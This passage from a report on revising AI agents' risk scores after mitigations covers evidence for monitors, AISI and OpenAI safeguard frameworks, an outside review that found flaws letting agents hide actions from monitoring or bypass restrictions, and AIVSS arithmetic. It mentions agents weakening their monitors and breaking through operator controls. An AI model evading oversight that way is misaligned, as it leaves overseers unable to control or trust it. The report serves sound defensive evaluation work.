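| 5. Effective in adaptive tests | Testers who know the design try to beat it and mostly fail | A lower attack success rate, and a lower harm rate for an agent that might evade the monitor |
| 6. Confirmed by outsiders | An independent team runs its own tests and checks any fixes | The same reductions, in decisions where a mistake would be severe |
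| 7. Confirmed in operation | Recall, coverage and response times hold up over months of real work | Lower residual risk in this deployment, for harms common enough to show up in its records |

A mitigation's rung is the highest one it reaches without skipping any below it. A monitor that has run quietly for six months but has had no adaptive test is on rung 4 at best, because it could be either preventing harm or missing it.

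The rung also applies to only one kind of harm. The same monitor might be on rung 4 for accidental deletions but on rung 2 for stolen passwords, if the testers have planted only one password theft. The company can then lower the harm rate for deletions but not for stolen passwords.

Narrower permissions require less testing than monitors before a score may change. If the agent's account has no access to the backups, the file system blocks every attempt, however the job is worded, so testers learn almost as much from a few direct checks as from hundreds of unseen jobs. They should still look for another way in, such as a password that the agent can read in a configuration file.

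Methods for the top rung are the least settled. NIST (2026) reviewed the monitoring of deployed AI systems, drawing on three workshops and a literature review, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. A company that claims confirmation in operation should therefore publish how it looked for harm as well as how much it found. When harms are too rare to show up in the company's records, the evidence has to come from rungs 5 and 6.

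### Why higher stakes need higher rungs

Suppose that giving the agent a lower score lets the company deploy it. The company gains *B* if the mitigation really works and loses *L* if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the mitigation works, deployment is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

If the gain and the possible loss are both $100,000, the company needs to be more than 50% sure. If the possible loss rises to $10 million, it needs to be about 99% sure.

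A test moves that probability by an amount that depends on how easily a useless mitigation could pass it:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a working mitigation passes / chance that a useless one passes)

In this invented example, a monitor is initially as likely to work as not. A working monitor passes a test on known cases 95% of the time, but a useless one passes 60% of the time because its builders tuned it on those cases. Passing therefore raises the probability that the monitor works from 50% to only 61%, which is high enough for the $100,000 risk but far too low for the $10 million one.

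An adaptive test is harder for both working and useless monitors to pass. Suppose a working monitor passes it 80% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time. Passing then multiplies the odds that the monitor works by 16, which raises the probability to 96%, still short of the 99% the company needs. Passing a further test by outsiders, which a working monitor is four times as likely to pass as a useless one, would raise the probability to just above 99%.

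The calculation assumes that the tests don't share blind spots. Outsiders who only rerun the developer's test would add much less evidence, because a monitor that passed it by luck or tuning will probably pass it again.

### UK AISI's five principles

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps for developers who want to show that their safeguards prevent misuse. AISI wrote the steps with malicious users in mind, but they need little change to apply to an agent that causes harm during ordinary work.

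The developer states what its safeguards must achieve to enforce each rule in its policies. A ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. AISI also recommends that the developer name the attackers it has considered and the assumptions it has made. The server agent's developer might require its safeguards to stop any deletion outside the agent's job before it completes, whether the cause is the agent's own mistake or a planted instruction. It might also state its assumption that no attacker already has an administrator's password. If someone later steals such a password, the company knows that its evidence no longer applies.

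The developer should write a safeguards plan that covers three types of safeguard. System safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the model, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. For the server agent, these could be the monitor and gate, a limit on which staff can assign it jobs, and a procedure for retesting the monitor after software updates. Developers often leave out maintenance safeguards because nothing goes wrong without them at first. The plan by itself is only rung 1.

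**Gathering and documenting evidence** can include attacking the whole set of safeguards or single components, testing on existing datasets, and running automated attacks. AISI considers it important that third parties collect some of the evidence or assess the developer's. Its summary of the principles does not rank these kinds of evidence, so a developer could complete this step using only results from existing datasets. A reviser using the ladder would ask for more before accepting a lower attack success rate.

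Safeguards that were strong enough at launch can weaken as people discover new jailbreaks, so the developer commits in advance to retesting them regularly.

The developer decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient by combining them into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. AISI recommends giving the justification to relevant third parties for criticism and publishing a version, redacted if necessary.

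The requirement should state from the start how many successful attacks are tolerable. If it says only that safeguards must "prevent" misuse, they will fail any serious test, because determined attackers nearly always succeed at least occasionally. Someone then has to set a limit, and if the developer leaves that until the last step, it will choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

### Turn safeguard tests into an estimate of risk

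AISI wrote an example safety case with the non-profit Redwood Research, the research training programme MATS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to try to show where such a number could come from. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to "a given context", so a case for one deployment doesn't automatically cover another.

AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises the argument, which concerns a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant:

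1. Testers attack the safeguards and estimate how much effort a malicious person would need to get round them. Because testing everything at once is often impractical, they can test components separately and combine the results.
2. The developer puts that effort into an "uplift model", which estimates how much real misuse the extra difficulty would deter. The model also uses tests of dangerous capabilities and an analysis of likely attackers.
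3. The developer compares the estimated risk with a limit it set beforehand.
4. After deployment, it keeps updating the estimate, for instance through repeated tests or a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks. If the risk becomes unacceptable, it strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment.

A much simpler model than AISI's, with invented figures, shows how the steps connect:

expected successes a year = people who try × share who persist long enough × chance of success if they persist

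Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to use an agent to break into a company's network. Without safeguards, the work takes two hours. If 80% of the attackers persist that long and 20% of those succeed, there are 160 break-ins. With safeguards, testers need 40 hours to get the same help from the agent. If only 10% of attackers would work that long and the same share of them succeed, the expected number falls to 20. This is below the developer's limit of 30, so the safeguards pass.

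Then someone publishes a jailbreak that cuts the work to eight hours, and 40% of attackers would persist for that long. The rate rises to 80 break-ins a year. If the jailbreak works for *d* days, the expected total for the year is

20 + 60 × *d* / 365

The total passes 30 after about 61 days. The safety case therefore depends on whether the developer can notice and fix a new jailbreak within two months, which the developer can test with a drill.

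#### The assumptions that carry most of the weight

The least certain figure is the share of attackers who would persist, because testers can time their own attempts but can't measure how long criminals would keep trying. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers who model residual risk may survey experts about attackers' resources and willingness to spend time, then vary each input to see which matter most. In this example, if 20% of attackers, rather than 10%, would work for 40 hours, the estimate doubles to 40 break-ins and the same safeguards fail. A developer that reports only the figure of 20 hides the fact that it depends on an opinion about attackers' persistence.

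Combining results from separate tests is also risky. If testers need 20 hours to get past a filter and 20 hours to avoid the account monitor, the total is 40 hours only if no single trick defeats both. A few tests of the complete system can check this, even when testing everything that way is impractical.

The final assumption is that the developer learns about new jailbreaks at about the same time as attackers. Paying for reports helps the developer learn about jailbreaks that people want to sell or show off, but someone who plans to use a jailbreak has a strong reason to keep it secret.

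#### Where the model breaks down for an agent with no malicious user

AISI designed the example for misuse, and much of it depends on human attackers giving up because they have other things to do or fear arrest. An agent that starts deleting the wrong files won't stop for those reasons and can continue until it reaches its step limit. An obstacle that takes a person 40 hours may also take the agent 20 minutes. Hours of human effort are therefore a poor measure of how well a safeguard contains an agent.

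The company can replace the number of attackers with the number of jobs the server agent does, which is easier to measure. If the agent does 100,000 jobs a year and attempts harm in 0.1% of them, it makes 100 attempts. Safeguards that stop 90% of attempts leave ten harmful episodes. As before, the company multiplies by the rate of attempts and the chance that nothing stops them, both of which it can estimate from tests.

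However, copies of an agent share the same weights, unlike attackers, who differ from one another. If an update raises the attempt rate to 1%, it does so in every copy at once, and the expected number of harmful episodes rises from ten to 100. Payments for jailbreaks would not show this change, so the live signal should be the number of attempts per 1,000 jobs, including those that safeguards stopped. That signal depends on a monitor that the agent might weaken, as two of OpenAI's coding agents did, so the company needs a separate check that the monitor is still running.

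### What counts as sufficient proof

OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids some of this difficulty by treating harm by a malicious user separately from harm by a misaligned model. For every plausible way severe harm could occur, OpenAI selects safeguards, decides how to measure them and sets an "efficacy threshold" for each. These thresholds amount to a burden of proof fixed in advance, although the framework doesn't include their values.

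To show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm by a known route, OpenAI has to establish at least one of five claims:

- The model can't carry out such tasks on its own.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
- It follows instructions consistently, and the instructions rule out the harm.
- Human and AI oversight detects harmful actions and prevents them.
- The system's design leaves the model no way to carry out the harm.

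The evidence OpenAI suggests varies in strength. For oversight, testers could train a hostile agent, or play one themselves, and test whether the monitors catch it. Studies could also show that the staff who receive alerts understand them and act before significant harm occurs. This would be rung 5 evidence. For human values, OpenAI suggests showing that user reports, monitoring and inspection of earlier deployments reveal no significant sign of unexpected failures. This is much weaker evidence, because the people and monitors may have missed the failures. OpenAI also suggests deliberately trying to provoke such failures, and a reviser should insist on these tests.

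To test the system's design, OpenAI proposes "canary evaluations", in which testers ask a model to break an easier version of a security control. If the model fails, the harder version in real use will probably hold. This gives an early warning with little effort, but it won't reveal a configuration mistake that exists only in the real system.

The framework leaves OpenAI considerable discretion. OpenAI will arrange outside tests of safeguards when it considers them warranted and can find testers of high enough quality. Its leadership can also decide without the internal advisory group. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it concludes that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and remains more protective than the other developer. A reviser should keep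 such a decision separate from the score, because relaxing the requirements does not change how dangerous the agent is.

The Frontier Model Forum describes what its members do or are exploring, so its document is more a list of methods than a set of requirements. Members may test controls both separately and together. Many developers also give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, including model weights or higher usage limits. The resulting estimate errs towards caution, which is appropriate when a score may be lowered. As an example of good documentation, the Forum cites Anthropic's report on the protections for Claude 4, which explains why the remaining risk is low enough and lists the conditions that must continue to hold.

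OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, allows for a safety margin and does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also writes a justification that includes foreseeable conditions in which its reasoning would no longer hold.

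The safety margin is worth copying. A company that can accept a 3% harm rate might require the measured rate, including its statistical uncertainty, to stay below 2%. But OpenAI doesn't give the size of its margins, and it calls its loss-of-control risk tiers exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. The document is also one company's account of its own compliance, so the Code may require more than it describes.

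#### The US practices for restarting an agent

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents break through an operator's controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies call AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order.

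Before restarting the agents, the operator should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanisms all work, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The operator should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by replaying it, and record the residual risk it has accepted. These checks correspond to rungs 2 and 3. They may justify a restart but not a lower harm rate.

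Other practices are more demanding, including attacking the controls before deployment. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend working with independent auditors and using AI systems in these attacks only where an AI that strays outside the exercise could not harm critical systems.

The practices cover only part of what someone revising a score needs. The agencies define an incident by the agent's "uninstructed" actions, and the National Law Review points out that this excludes actions caused by planted instructions. An operator could follow every recovery step after an incident that meets this definition and still have no new evidence about the agent's attack success rate.

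| Source | Evidence of sufficient safeguards | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A measured result and a threshold for each safeguard | Testing when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible |
| Frontier Model Forum | Tests of controls separately and together | One of several options |
| OpenAI's account of its practice under the EU Code | Residual risk within acceptable levels after a margin, with a written justification | Expert advice where available and appropriate |
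| US agencies | Working controls, a check against the incident, and attacks on controls and monitors | Recommended partnership with auditors and evaluators |

None of the four gives a numerical pass mark for safeguards that someone revising a score could adopt. The US agencies leave the decision to restart to senior leaders, who must be satisfied with the risk, and different leaders could be satisfied by very different evidence.

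In September 2026, OpenAI also put forward a proposal on safety cases but admitted that they remain an aspiration. Until developers can produce complete safety cases, a partial one that lists its missing evidence is more useful to someone revising a score than a polished one that fills the gaps with assumptions.

### What an outside review can change

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried out a closer form of outside review at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher, who worked on site, using OpenAI's devices, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA reported in October that the researchers had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let Codex agents bypass security restrictions and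 act with all of their user's permissions.

OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

To see what this record would justify, a reviser can imagine the same findings for the server agent. In the earlier example, the agent attempts harm in 5% of episodes, and the monitor and staff stop 60% of the attempts, leaving a harm rate of 2%. That rate would rise to 3.5% if the agent hid half of its attempts from the monitor, and to 5% if it hid all of them. Finding a vulnerability doesn't show how often an agent would use it, so the company should replace its 2% with a range of 2% to 5%.

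The developers' announcement of a patch is only rung 1 evidence, so the range should stay where it is. If the reviewers then repeat the exploit and it fails, that reason for the wider range no longer applies, and the company can return to 2%. It has no grounds for a lower figure, because it measured the 2% in tests where the agent never used the exploit.

By the same reasoning, the METR and Redwood review justifies less confidence in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July, but it is not evidence that any harm rate has fallen since. OpenAI's statement also covers only flaws that affected production safeguards. The Hugging Face incident began in internal evaluations, so anyone assessing OpenAI's research work should ask separately about flaws that did not affect those safeguards.

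The reviewers assessed the system as it existed on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The parts where they found no exploits may have changed too. Another review would have to repeat the known exploits and look for new ones.

Two reviewers could also estimate how many flaws they have missed by searching separately before they compare notes. Suppose one finds eight, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. The usual estimate of the total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, and together they have found ten, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious flaws.

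#### How independent the reviewers were

METR and Redwood had unusually deep access, but OpenAI kept control over what the public learned. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. CNA notes that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not independently disclose what had been removed. The reviewers said they expected greater transparency in future.

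METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers a better arrangement. It covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR states that the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This statement lets readers trust the published version without seeing what was redacted.

These limits weaken favorable findings more than unfavorable ones. Reviewers have little reason to invent vulnerabilities, and OpenAI didn't dispute the ones they reported, so the findings are strong evidence that the flaws existed. A summary that reported no vulnerabilities under the same terms would have been weaker evidence of safety, because readers couldn't tell what had been left out.

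A company that lets reviewers in and publishes their findings can also look worse than one that allows no review. The reviser can correct for this by giving the unreviewed agent a wide score range as well, since nobody has shown that its monitor lacks the same flaws.

Outsiders can usefully review a developer's evidence without entering its offices. Redwood Research argues for external checks on whether companies have adequate evidence for their claims about risk. It has published a trial review of this kind, in which it mostly agreed with the analysis it examined. Reviewers can catch a conclusion that goes beyond the data, but not data that the developer recorded wrongly or left out.

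### Cost, secrecy and delay

Developers can reasonably object that this testing is expensive. The adaptive re-test of the ticket filter took 20 testers, working in pairs, 40 hours each. At $100 an hour, those 800 hours would cost $80,000, which is not worth spending on an agent whose worst mistake would cost $5,000. The developer of such an agent can stop at rung 4 and report that it did. Developers can also share the expense, because a supplier that tests a monitor thoroughly can give the results to every customer. Each customer would then need to test only what differs in its own set-up, such as its permissions and staff response times. OpenAI similarly expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next, with little new testing.

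Secrecy is harder to settle. AI companies worry that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA. Detailed descriptions of safeguards could also help attackers. Requiring evaluators to use company devices that stay on the premises addresses the first worry, and redactions address much of the second. Neither worry is a reason to stop reviewers from saying that something important is missing or confirming that a patch works, since a sentence on either point would not help a rival.

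The company can switch on a monitor as soon as the monitor passes basic checks, and revise the agent's score later, once it has the required evidence. Switching it on early matters most if it works well. For example, if it cuts harm from 5% to 2%, every week without it causes avoidable damage. Waiting to revise the score delays only the decisions that depend on a lower score, such as giving the agent access to more servers.

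Even then, the company need not keep the agent idle. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations to start agents on clearly defined, low-risk tasks and keep reassessing them, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The server agent could start on machines whose data the company can restore within an hour. The company could collect evidence there on false alarms and response times while the outside testers finish, although this would show little about how the agent behaves when it can reach the only copy of the backups.

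## Calculate, report and renew the revised score

Testing produces several results, such as a harm rate, an attack success rate and a monitor's recall. Managers and customers often want a single severity rating that they can compare with the ratings of other software. Converting the results into that rating needs as much care as the tests, because the rating can fall even when the agent has not improved.

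### The AIVSS formula

The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026).

AIVSS rates one flaw at a time, not the whole agent. It starts from the flaw's base score under CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. It adds an uplift because an agent can act on a flaw without waiting for a person, and then applies a mitigation factor:

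AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

The uplift fills part of the gap between the base score and 10. Its size depends mainly on ten features of the agent. The assessor scores each feature 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds the scores to get the factor sum. The last column below shows the scores for the server-maintenance agent from earlier sections.

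| Factor | What earns the full 1.0 | Server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts on live or critical systems without a person's approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of databases | 1.0 |
| Language | Plans and uses tools directly from ordinary-language instructions | 1.0 |
| Context | Makes decisions from many signals in its surroundings | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely in behaviour, with weak guardrails | 0.5 |
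| Opacity | Takes actions that nobody can trace to a reason | 1.0 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory between sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex arrangements with other agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools, or write and run code | 1.0 |
| Factor sum | | 8.0 |

The threat multiplier is 1.0 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default as high as 0.97 because many attacks on agents are just text and attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

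Suppose an instruction hidden in a support ticket can make the server agent delete backups, and the flaw has a CVSS base score of 6.0. Then

uplift = (10 − 6.0) × 0.8 × 0.97 = 3.104

and the score before mitigation is 9.104, which rounds to 9.1. The severity bands are Critical from 9.0, High from 7.0 to 8.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9 and Low below that, so this flaw is Critical.

The assessor then chooses one of three mitigation factors.

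| Mitigation factor | Condition | Server agent's score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the default) | Mitigations are absent or ineffective | 9.1 | Critical |
| 0.83 (partial) | Some exist, but they are incomplete, hard to enforce reliably or not validated under realistic attack | 7.6 | High |
| 0.67 (strong) | They are effective, validated and consistently enforceable in real operation | 6.1 | Medium |

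### Why the mitigation factor stops at 0.67

The minimum factor is 0.67, so even the best mitigations can lower a score by only a third. OWASP explains that agents behave in ways that validated mitigations can't fully cover, so some risk always remains. It calls the minimum provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work.

Because of the limit, a monitor that stops 95% of harmful actions and one that stops 99.9% can both receive a multiplier of 0.67, although the weaker one lets through 50 times as many harmful actions. The highest possible score is 10, so a strong rating always lowers a flaw's score to 6.7 or less, which turns every Critical flaw into a Medium one. The decision to rate mitigations as strong therefore needs more evidence than any other input to the formula.

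The formula also scores a repaired flaw too high. If the developer cut the server agent's access so far that the flaw's CVSS score fell from 6.0 to 0, the uplift would grow and the result would still be 7.8. Once direct checks show that the route is closed, the assessor should remove the flaw from the list instead of rescoring it.

### How much evidence partial credit needs

The definition of partial mitigation includes mitigations that nobody has validated under realistic attack, so a company could install a monitor, never test it against attacks, and claim a drop from 9.1 to 7.6. But OWASP explains the default of 1.0 by saying that assessors should assume weak mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated mitigations. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and anyone revising a score should follow the stricter one.

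The evidence ladder offers a way to do this, though the pairing is a suggestion and not part of AIVSS. The hidden instruction in the support ticket is an attack, so a mitigation should get credit against it only on the evidence of an adaptive test. If attackers who know the design succeed less often but still get through regularly, the mitigation is partial. If they rarely get through and the mitigation blocks actions when it breaks down, it is strong. The ticket filter that cut successful adaptive attacks from 60% to 35% would count as partial and receive 0.83.

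### Counting the same mitigation twice

Suppose the server agent's developer requires a person to approve every action and adds complete logging. The assessor rates the two controls together as partial mitigation, which gives 7.6. The controls also appear to change the agent's features. Requiring approval for every action lowers the autonomy factor from 1 to 0, and the opacity factor also falls from 1 to 0 if the logs make every action traceable. The factor sum is then 6, and the uplift is 2.328.

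| Where the assessor counts approval and logging | Calculation | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (6.0 + 3.104) × 1.0 | 9.1 | Critical |
| Mitigation factor only | (6.0 + 3.104) × 0.83 | 7.6 | High |
| Agent's features only | (6.0 + 2.328) × 1.0 | 8.3 | High |
| Both | (6.0 + 2.328) × 0.83 | 6.9 | Medium |

Counting the controls once gives a High rating whichever place the assessor chooses. Counting them twice gives Medium, with no additional protection.

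The scoring part of the AIVSS document has no rule against this. An assessor could even do it in good faith, because the guidance recommends reducing autonomy and increasing human oversight when an agent's features account for most of a score, and also credits mitigations through the mitigation factor.

The company can avoid the problem by assigning each control to one place and recording the choice. Controls that limit what the agent may do, such as approval, narrower permissions and shorter memory, fit best among the features, while monitors and filters, which catch bad actions or inputs, fit best in the mitigation factor. If approval lowers the autonomy factor to 0 and the ticket filter earns partial credit, the score is (6.0 + 2.716) × 0.83, or 7.2, which is still High.

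If full logging alone lowers the opacity factor from 1 to 0, the score falls from 9.1 to 8.7 and the rating from Critical to High. But logs don't stop a deletion unless someone reads them in time. A zero for opacity is also hard to justify for a language model, because a log of its commands records what it did but not necessarily why. A value of 0.5 would be more realistic, but it would still lower the score to 8.9 and the rating to High.

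### Read the rating as a band, and name the version

AIVSS scores rank flaws by severity but don't measure the amount of harm. The score fell 16%, from 9.1 to 7.6, but the mitigation might have prevented 20% of the harm or 80%. OWASP advises assessors to compare severity bands, ignore small differences within a band, and never average the scores of different flaws. A company that needs to know how much harm it has prevented should use the harm rate.

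Small scoring disagreements can change an agent's band when its score is near a boundary. A half-point change in one factor moves the server agent's score by about 0.2, enough to take it from Critical to High. Two people can score the factors separately and report the range. If their factor sums are 7 and 9, the score before mitigation is between 8.7 and 9.5.

The version of the formula can make a much larger difference. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, uses AIVSS version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum instead of adding an uplift. One threat in that analysis has a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 5.0:

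version 0.5: (8.9 + 5.0) / 2 × 0.97 = 6.7, or Medium

version 0.8: 8.9 + (1.1 × 0.5 × 0.97) = 9.4, or Critical

The comparison assumes that an assessor using version 0.8 would give the same factor scores. Under the same assumption, the server agent's flaw scores 6.8 in version 0.5 and 9.1 in version 0.8. A company that scored its agent with version 0.8 before adding a monitor and with version 0.5 afterwards would report a large improvement even if the monitor did nothing.

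*Beyond the Mandate* sets one good example by ranking the threats as they stand before anyone deploys the protocol with controls, so it applies no discount for mitigations. A reviser should calculate and keep the unmitigated score as well, for the same reason that developers should publish both pre- and post-mitigation test results.

### A scheme that rates single actions

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) describes a method for rating each action an agent might take, either before deployment or while the agent is working. A language model scores the action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy or security, and people can correct its scores. AURA then takes a weighted average of these scores and multiplies it by 100. Under the sample thresholds, actions below 30 go ahead automatically, those from 30 to 60 need some mitigation, and those above 60 go to a person.

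This scheme is more useful than AIVSS for deciding whether to let an agent run a particular command, because the rating leads directly to a response. But an average can hide one serious problem. Suppose the server agent wants to delete a folder, and the action scores 1.0 for data loss and 0.1 on each of nine other dimensions. With equal weights, the result is

100 × (1.0 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 19

The sample thresholds would allow the deletion. AURA's optional measure of how unevenly the risk is spread comes to 54 out of 100 here. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing the outliers when the average is low but the spread is high, so a company should never use the thresholds without also checking the spread.

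An average can also make an agent look safer when mitigations reduce only minor risks. If a developer reduced the nine minor scores to zero, the rating would fall from 19 to 10 even though the risk of data loss had not changed.

AURA and AIVSS both depend on judgements that an assessor can make without running any tests. A company can use either to sort risks, but it should put the test results beside the rating.

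### Credit for several layers

If a monitor and a human approver each miss 10% of harmful actions and fail independently, 1% of harmful actions get past both. In the earlier example, they shared half their misses, so 5% got past both.

Misses can overlap even when the layers have nothing in common, because some harmful actions are simply harder to spot. For example, suppose 90% of harmful actions are obvious and each layer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are well disguised, and each layer misses 82% of those. Each layer then misses 10% overall. The share that gets past both is

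0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068, or 6.8%

This is nearly seven times the 1% the company would get by multiplying the overall miss rates. A third layer with the same weaknesses would reduce the figure only to 5.5%, whereas multiplying would give 0.1%. The company would gain more from a layer that works differently, such as removing the agent's access to the backups.

Testers therefore have to measure joint misses. They can plant 500 harmful actions in a sandbox and show each one to both layers, so that each layer judges every action whatever the other decides. If the monitor and the approver each miss 50 actions, and 25 of those are the same, the joint miss rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.4% to 7.3%. Multiplying the separate miss rates of 10% would have predicted only five joint misses.

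If reviewers' time is limited, the testers can show the approver only the 50 actions that the monitor missed, mixed with ordinary requests, and still learn how much the approver adds. But to show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is no higher than 1%, the testers would need about 300 planted actions with no joint misses.

Rating schemes treat layered mitigations differently. AIVSS has one mitigation factor for the whole set, so an assessor shouldn't multiply two partial credits of 0.83 to get 0.69, which is nearly the credit for strong mitigation. The threat-rating guide for agents *risk scoring* gives a fully implemented mitigation its full intended credit, regardless of the state of the others. A mitigation that covers only some of the ways an attack could happen counts as half implemented. This coverage rule is sensible, but full implementation is weaker evidence than measured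 performance, because a fully installed filter can still let through a third of attacks.

### What to put in the report

The standard AIVSS report format has fields for the CVSS score, the ten factors, the threat multiplier, the mitigation factor and the result. It has no fields for the evidence behind the mitigation factor or for an expiry date, so a company has to add them.

The entry below continues the server example, using invented figures throughout. The first version of the monitor blocked too much useful work, so the developer adjusted its threshold and the testers ran a new comparison on 400 unseen jobs.

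| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and use | Server maintenance on machines that hold backups |
| Configuration | Exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and agent framework; permissions; monitor version and threshold; what happens after a block |
| Harm rate before mitigation | 40 of 400 jobs, or 10% (95% interval 7.4% to 13.3%) |
| Harm rate after mitigation | 14 of 400 jobs, or 3.5% (2.1% to 5.8%) |
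| Reduction | 6.5 percentage points (3.6 to 9.4); 31 jobs changed from harmful to harmless and 5 the other way |
| Jobs completed | 70% before, 67% after |
| Attack success rate | Not revised, as there has been no adaptive test of the monitor |
| AIVSS v0.8, hidden instruction in a ticket | 9.1 before and after (base 6.0, factor sum 8, threat multiplier 0.97, mitigation factor 1.0) |
| Strongest test passed | Accidental deletions on unseen jobs (rung 4) |
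| Untested conditions | Planted instructions, stolen passwords, helper agents, more than 50 jobs a day |
| Expiry | 90 days after the test, or earlier if a listed event cancels the revision |
| Evidence | Location of the run records, and the name of the person who judged them |

The entry supports only a lower harm rate for accidental deletions. It also shows that the AIVSS score didn't change, and why. The untested conditions are just as useful, because a manager can use them to see which changes would put the agent in situations the evidence doesn't cover.

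Run records should be detailed enough to investigate problems discovered later. A commentary in SC Media recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, with the test software version, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, and the configuration of the model and its safeguards. It gives the example of Irregular, a company that tests AI models, which said that its customers' disclosures of models reaching real systems traced back to one underlying problem in a single test scenario. A customer can find out whether such a problem affected its own results only if the records show which runs used the faulty set-up.

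### What cancels a revised score

A revised score is valid only while the tested configuration and the threats stay the same. The company should list in advance which events would cancel which scores.

| Event | Scores cancelled | What the company can still use |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a supplier's update to the old one | All behaviour and monitoring results, before and after mitigation | Direct checks of permissions |
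| New tools or permissions | Both scores for anything the agent can now do | Results for unaffected actions |
| A new attack gets past the mitigation | Attack success rate | Harm rate on jobs without an attacker |
| A safeguard fails or someone switches it off | Post-mitigation scores, from the time of the failure | Pre-mitigation scores |
| Someone finds a fault in the test environment | Every result from the affected runs | Results from other runs |
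| The agent gets wider autonomy | Both scores at the new setting | Scores at the old setting, if the company goes back to it |

A failed safeguard and a new model call for different responses. If the server agent's monitor stops working, the company can go back to the pre-mitigation harm rate of 10%. Changing the model makes that rate out of date too, and old logs are a poor guide to what the new model will do.

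OWASP tells assessors to rescore an agent after material changes to its design, after significant changes in the threats, and at scheduled reviews. Its examples include new models, tools and attack techniques, but not a failed safeguard or a decision to stop requiring approval. A company that relied only on the examples could fail to rescore the agent after either one.

The AIVSS score also barely changes when a new attack appears. If criminals start using the hidden instruction, the threat multiplier rises from 0.97 to 1.0 and the unmitigated score from 9.1 to 9.2. With partial credit, the score stays at 7.6. If the attack defeats the mitigation, the assessor has to withdraw the credit, because nothing else in the formula will show the change.

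#### Detecting the changes automatically

People may not notice some of these events. A supplier can update a model without telling its customers, and an employee can change the agent's instructions without thinking of it as a new version. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a register for financial firms in which an agent can run only while its status is "validated". The system automatically changes that status if the agent's reasoning drifts too far from its tested pattern, if another agent it depends on fails validation, or if the supplier changes the model. The register checks for model changes by regularly querying the supplier's system.

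In a simulation of 17 agents, when one agent failed, the system blocked the six that depended on it directly or indirectly and left the other ten running. This precaution is useful to a company whose server agent takes instructions from a planning agent, because a fault in the planning agent can make the server agent's own score meaningless.

Automatic triggers can also cancel far too much. In the same simulation, a common way of setting the drift threshold flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents that were behaving normally. Narayanan and Nagaraj avoided this by calibrating the threshold with the same calculation that the live monitor used. Normal behavior and drift may be harder to tell apart in real agents, so a company should measure the trigger's false alarm rate before letting it stop any work.

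### When the new model is harder to monitor

GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than that of earlier models, so a company that switches to Astra but keeps the same monitor could lose some of the protection it had measured.

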